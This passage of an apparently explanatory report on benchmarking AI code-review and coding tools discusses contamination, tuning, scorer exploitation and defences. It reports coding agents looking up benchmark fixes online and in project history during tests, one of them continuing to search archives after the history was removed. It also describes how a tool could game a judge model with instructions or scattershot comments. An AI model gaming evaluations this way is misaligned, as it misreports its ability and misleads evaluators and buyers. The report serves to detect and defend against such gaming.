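Random assignment makes the comparison fairer, but a tool could still win by writing persuasive comments about minor problems. A better trial would also count the bugs people find after each pull request is merged.

Such bugs are uncommon enough to require a large trial. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of pull requests with an escaped bug under the two tools, the number of pull requests each tool needs is about:

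n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Firefox's bug tracker links about 12% of merged pull requests to later bugs. An experiment would need about 3,800 pull requests per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. With about 240 per tool, as in the TATA 1mg experiment, the share would have to fall to about 5% for the same chance of detection.

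The trial also needs a way to connect later bugs to earlier pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses a rough method in a study of AI-written code. For each merged pull request, it checks whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. Fixes within 7 days were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written pull requests, but new features, which should not depend on earlier bugs, were also 4.8 points more common. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Authors who used AI were apparently just busier, which would explain the extra fixes even if their code had no more bugs. A trial of AI reviewers could include the same comparison with new features.

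Another option is to count reverted changes. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a system that lets developers review some of their own changes with AI help, and monitors how often those changes are reverted compared with ordinary ones. Only eligible changes can go through the system, so a low revert rate might reflect which changes were selected, as with Meta's RADAR. Counting reverts also misses bugs that developers fix without undoing the original change.

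A company could learn more from each pull request by running both tools and posting the comments of only one, chosen at random. When a bug surfaced later, the company could check whether either tool had reported it. This would double the cost of AI reviews, but it would reveal cases where the tool whose comments were hidden had found a bug that the other missed.

No public study appears to have randomly assigned competing AI reviewers to pull requests and then compared the bugs that escaped review. Martian can't do this by observing public projects, because the projects choose their own tools. A large software company could, if it were willing to run two reviewers for several months.

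## Keeping a public benchmark from being memorised or gamed

Live measurement can use pull requests written after a model's training ended, but a fixed public set gets older and better known. A tool may eventually score higher on it than on comparable new code. This can happen in four ways, each with different signs.

| Route | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model's training data included the cases or their answers | The model supplies details that nobody gave it, or its score drops on newer or disguised cases |
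| Tuning to the test | The maker adjusts the tool until it does well on the public set | The score improves on public cases but not on similar hidden ones |
| Exploiting the scorer | The tool's output satisfies the scoring rule without doing the job | The same output loses credit under a stricter check |
| Answer lookup | During the test, the tool finds the later fix in the project's history or online | Logs show the search, and the score drops when the builder removes access |

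Contamination and tuning can happen without dishonesty. Model developers collect public code in bulk, and a vendor that studies its product's mistakes on a public benchmark is doing ordinary engineering. The score still misleads buyers who treat it as a forecast of how the tool will perform on their own code.

### What happened to SWE-bench

The coding benchmark *SWE-bench* (2023) has had all of these problems. Its tasks were realistic, but the answer to each was already public in a merged pull request. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, which became a standard benchmark for new models.

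OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned.

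The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6 percentage points to its score. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the Django version that introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change that had fixed a Django bug when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another judge model to check the strongest examples for leaked answers.

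OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, a model that passes 80% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Either the tests for those tasks are too lenient, or the model guessed or knew what they required.

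### Testing for memorised cases

A model may benefit from having seen a task even if it can't recite the answer. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) looked for this advantage by giving two Claude models only the text of a bug report, without the code or a list of its files, and asking which files the fix would change. The table shows how often they named every file correctly.

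| Source of the bug reports | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 63% |
| BeetleBox (five other Python projects) | 12% | 12% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 19% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 8% |

Some of the gap may have other causes, such as fixes in the other collections involving more files. When one correct file was enough, the models scored 71% to 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 30% to 45% elsewhere. The difference is still large, but it could come from knowing Django well or from remembering particular tasks.

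In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects instead. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the programs did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could be renamed `LedgerSuite`.

| Model | Solved in the original projects | Solved in the disguised projects |
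|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Changing the names lowered the solve rate more than any other single step. To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that familiarity explains the earlier drop. But if the model had again lost about a quarter of its successes, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

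A model can also learn an answer without seeing the pull request that contained it, because a bug fix usually stays in the code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the fixes in six bug-fixing benchmarks were still present in the projects' code. Its method first tests whether a model can complete rare snippets from a project, which suggests that the model trained on that project. It then checks whether the fix was in the code at the model's training cutoff.

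Wu and colleagues removed the suspect tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual counterpart. The top ten systems' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which they attribute to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems. However, the remaining tasks include some whose fixes developers later replaced, and these may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

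Companies can check their own results for signs of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench scores and excluded the suspect problems from the headline figures. This makes each score more credible, but if companies exclude different problems, their scores are no longer directly comparable.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that hasn't memorised a fix may still be able to look it up. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes tests by Cursor, which makes coding tools and its own models. An AI auditor read the logs of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent had found the merged pull request or the corrected file online, and in 9% it had searched the project's stored history for the fix. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful attempts.

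Cursor then deleted the history and blocked internet access, except to approved sites for installing software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so a harness that is adequate for one generation of models may not be for the next.

If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It apparently could solve most of them without help. Evidence that a tool looked up answers is therefore a good reason to distrust its score, but it doesn't prove that the tool lacks the skill.

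*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a case at Poolside, another developer of coding models. The first sign of a problem was that a model in training gained an implausible 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend, without a similar gain on other benchmarks. It had been reading the fixes in the projects' later history. After Poolside removed that history, the model searched for the original projects on GitHub, and then in web archives and package registries, which store published versions of software.

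The original SWE-bench had the same leak. On Hacker News, one member of its team called this "simply a classic bug" and said they had fixed it. Another said it seemed to affect only more recent models, which helps explain why nobody had noticed it sooner.

### Tuning to the test and exploiting the scorer

Tuning is harder to detect because the model has no answer to recite and the logs contain no suspicious search. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers often tune the software around a model on parts of SWE-bench. It collects new tasks from GitHub to compare scores on old and new tasks.

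| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks from March and April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |

The lower scores in the right-hand column prove little, because the new tasks may be harder. The change between versions is more informative, since the model improved by 4.5 points on the public benchmark but did not improve on the new tasks. Even this is weak evidence of tuning, because contamination could produce the same pattern and a real gain of nearly 3 points on the new tasks would be within the margin of error.

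A vendor can inflate its score by trying many versions of its tool and keeping the best. Suppose it tests 20 versions of the tool's instructions on 100 known issues, and every version has a true recall of 60%. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 69% on average. Versions of the same tool usually succeed and fail on many of the same issues, so the real inflation would be smaller. Vendors have been able to do this with Greptile's 50 pull requests since July 2025.

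Exploiting the scorer is different because the output itself is deficient. When Yao and colleagues ran additional tests on solutions that had passed five coding benchmarks, the overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. Some of the inadequate solutions were written to game the original tests, while others missed a requirement that those tests didn't check.

To game the benchmark, a code-review tool would have to exploit the judge model or matching rule that scores its comments. It could list several possible faults in one comment to raise the chance that one matches the answer key, use phrases that a particular judge tends to accept, or include instructions to the judge. To check for this, the builder can have people and a different judge model rescore the saved reviews. If one tool's score falls much more than the others', it probably depended on a weakness in the original judge.

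### What carries over to code review

Code-review benchmarks built from open-source projects have the same weakness as SWE-bench, because the review comments and later fixes are public. CR-Bench-v2 takes its bugs from SWE-bench, so a model that has memorised one of those fixes can use it to identify the bug in the pull request that introduced it. Martian publishes the answer key for its fixed set as files on GitHub, where an agent with web access could find them.

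Planting new faults in old code doesn't completely solve the problem. In the earlier product cache example, the builder changed an expiry time from 300,000 to 300. A model that remembered the original file could notice the changed number without working out which unit the cache uses. Using unpublished code would prevent this.

Kumar argues that memorisation helps little with issues that require tracing connections between files, because a model can't resolve them by retrieving a fix. This is doubtful for code review, because a model that remembers the human reviewer's comment can repeat its conclusion without tracing those connections.

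The size of the effect may be quite different for code review, however, because most of these studies tested agents that fix bugs. Chen and colleagues also tested answering questions about code, which is closer to review because the model doesn't have to write a fix. When they disguised three projects, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell only from 73.0 to 72.4. A drop of about 10 points on SWE-bench therefore doesn't justify subtracting 10 points from a review score.

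### Defences and their costs

Each defence stops only some of the routes, so a builder has to combine several.

| Defence | What it mainly stops | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out answers | Training on the answer key and tuning to it | Outsiders can't check the key, and vendors can label the public cases themselves |
| Fresh cases | Contamination | The builder must keep labelling, and scores from different periods are hard to compare |
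| Frozen repositories without later history | Lookup in the project's own files | The answer may still be online |
| No network access | Lookup online | Most hosted products can't run, and other tools can't read online documentation |
| Submission limits | Tuning by repeated trial | Vendors get less feedback and may enter under several names |
| An independent runner | Selective reporting and special settings | Someone has to pay for the runs, and everyone has to trust the runner |
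| Versioned releases | Unannounced changes to the cases or rules | The runner must test every tool again on each version |

None of these reliably stops a tool from exploiting the scorer. That requires better scoring rules and people who check samples of the results.

**Fresh cases.** Badertdinov and colleagues record when each task appeared and flag any result from a model released after the task appeared. They automated the work to keep a steady supply of new tasks, which lowered quality somewhat. On one sample, the model that judges whether a task's tests are correct was right 67% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 56% of the time.

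A bug may not surface until months after the merge, so a pull request recent enough to be absent from training data may be too recent to have a complete answer key. Review comments are available immediately, but they leave out whatever the reviewers missed.

Kumar used pull requests from a six-month period. To reduce the risk that models had been trained on them, Kumar favoured less popular projects and those under the GPL, a licence that places conditions on reuse, and excluded pull requests that closely resembled known benchmark material. These choices also make the cases less typical of widely used software. Kumar acknowledges that some risk remains and recommends using only pull requests merged after each model's training data ended.

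**Frozen repositories.** Cursor's sealed harness removes the entire history, including old commits that might help a reviewer understand why the code looks as it does. Superconductor's clean-up step keeps the history up to the starting point and removes everything later, along with the links to other copies. Keeping the earlier history is better for testing review, because developers normally have access to past changes.

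**No network access.** Poolside had difficulty blocking GitHub because the test software needed the site for installation and scoring. Cursor still allows access to package registries, but a registry may contain a later release of the same project with the bug already fixed. The harness should also block newer versions of the project under test.

Adams and colleagues also told the agent not to look for existing solutions, which reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it. An explicit rule still makes it fair to penalise a tool that breaks it.

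**Submission limits.** In the example with 20 equally good versions, limiting a vendor to two submissions would lower its average best score from 69% to about 63%. The limit has to apply to companies rather than product names, and it can't control how often a vendor practises on public cases.

Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves, five times, with the same instructions. This prevents a developer from presenting the results of several attempts as one. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.3% of the new tasks in an average run, but 32.4% in at least one of the five runs. A developer who reported the second figure without explanation would seem to have a much better model.

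Numbered versions let readers tell whether two scores came from the same test. OpenAI's audits show that even carefully reviewed benchmarks need corrections. If the builder removes broken cases without changing the version number, a tool's score may rise for no apparent reason.

### Why secrecy weakens with each run

A builder can test an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on private computers without revealing the cases. Most commercial code reviewers run on their makers' servers, so testing one exposes the cases to its maker. To test one on Martian's fixed set, for example, the builder copies the 50 pull requests into a GitHub organisation where the product is installed and lets it review them.

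Testing a hosted product on hidden cases gives those cases to its maker. The maker wouldn't have the answer key, but its engineers could read the code and write their own. The company's terms may forbid it from keeping customers' code or training on it, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether it complied. Testing ten hosted products means sending the hidden cases to ten or more companies, since some products pass the code on to another company's model.

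The builder also can't cut a hosted product off from the internet or inspect everything it does there. Removing later history from the copied repository still helps, but the product may find the original project online. Private code is safer because no later fix is public.

Whoever runs the benchmark can slow the loss by using only some of the hidden cases in each round and then retiring them. A set of 300 issues could supply three rounds of 100, but the margin of error on each score would rise from about 6 percentage points to about 10. They can also run the test from an ordinary customer account, so that the vendor can't easily recognise it and give it special treatment.

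### Openness and secrecy

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders find mistakes and conflicts of interest in it. Zhou and Carderera de Diego presented GitHub's ReviewBench as an open benchmark, and outsiders could examine how much of its answer key came from Copilot only because the key was public. OpenAI could likewise audit SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro task by task because those tasks were public. If they had been secret, other companies would have seen only that their models kept failing some of them.

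Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check, though. OpenAI published its audit 18 months after releasing SWE-benchVerified, and at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. In the meantime, companies continued to use the scores in their announcements.

The argument for secrecy is that a public test may stop working when it becomes important. As companies advertise their scores more, they have more reason to tune their products to the test, and more copies of the cases and answers appear online. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write privately. It also recommends that builders of public benchmarks protect their files with passwords and include canary strings, unique markers that let model developers find the files and remove them from training data. The markers work only if developers filter for them and websites that copy the cases also copy the markers.

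Users of a secret benchmark have to trust whoever runs it. That is a serious problem if a vendor runs it and sells one of the tools being tested, because outsiders can't tell whether the cases favour that tool. Secrecy is therefore much more useful when an independent organisation runs the benchmark.

Some benchmarks publish some of their tasks and keep the rest private. According to Tessl, SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks divided among public, held-out and commercial code bases. Epoch AI has released 22 of the 25 programs in its coding benchmark MirrorCode and kept three private. Outsiders can examine most of MirrorCode, but three programs are too few to reliably measure a modest difference between public and private scores.

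Martian intends its fixed and live tests to check each other, and plans to use disagreements between them to correct the benchmark.

Augment reported first place on the fixed set but was not in the top five on the live one in July 2026. Its staff helped write the answer key, which may explain the difference, but so may the different dates, users and definitions of precision and recall. There would be stronger evidence of tuning to the fixed set if a new version of a tool scored much higher on that set but no higher on the live one, with similar users before and after.

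### A test with public and hidden halves

A tool's scores on public and hidden cases are much easier to compare when both sets come from the same source. For example, a builder could collect 600 known issues, each from a different pull request, then publish a random 300 and hide the rest. If a tool finds 180 of the public issues (60%) and 144 of the hidden ones (48%), the gap is 12 percentage points.

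If the issues are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 300 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 300) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points

The 95% interval is therefore 12 ± 1.96 × 4.0, or about 4 to 20 points. If the tool were equally good on both halves, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3 times in 1,000. The gap is strong evidence that the public score overstates how well the tool would do on similar unpublished cases.

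That conclusion depends on how the builder divided the cases. If the public half came from older or simpler pull requests, a tool that had never seen the cases could have the same gap. Random assignment makes the halves equally difficult on average, and the interval allows for chance differences. The builder can also test a model that predates all the cases. If it also scores 12 points higher on the public half, that half is probably easier.

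The interval also depends on whether the issues are independent. With about six issues per pull request and the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier for Qodo's benchmark, it would run from just below 0 to about 24 points, so the 12-point gap would no longer be statistically significant.

The gap also doesn't reveal its cause or prove that anyone cheated. The model may have trained on the public cases, the vendor may have tuned the product on them, or the tool may have found their published answers online. If the builder can run the tool locally, further tests can help to separate these explanations:

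- If disguising the public code removes most of the gap, familiarity with that code is the likely cause.
- If blocking the network removes it, the tool was probably looking up answers.
- If neither has much effect, tuning becomes more likely, although the disguise may have left some memorised clues.

A tool that exploits the scorer may show no gap between its public and hidden scores, because a trick that works on public cases will usually work on hidden ones too. People still have to check samples from both sets.

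The hidden score of 48% isn't necessarily the tool's true recall either. The hidden cases may come from projects that were prominent in the model's training data, and the answers may be online even if the builder never published them. If the vendor received the hidden cases in an earlier test, the tool's hidden score may also have risen, which would shrink the gap between its public and hidden scores and make the tool look more trustworthy.

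A small gap is weak evidence of a clean result. With 300 issues in each half, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 11 points. A vendor that gained 5 points from tuning would usually go undetected, and that gain could easily move its tool from third place to first.
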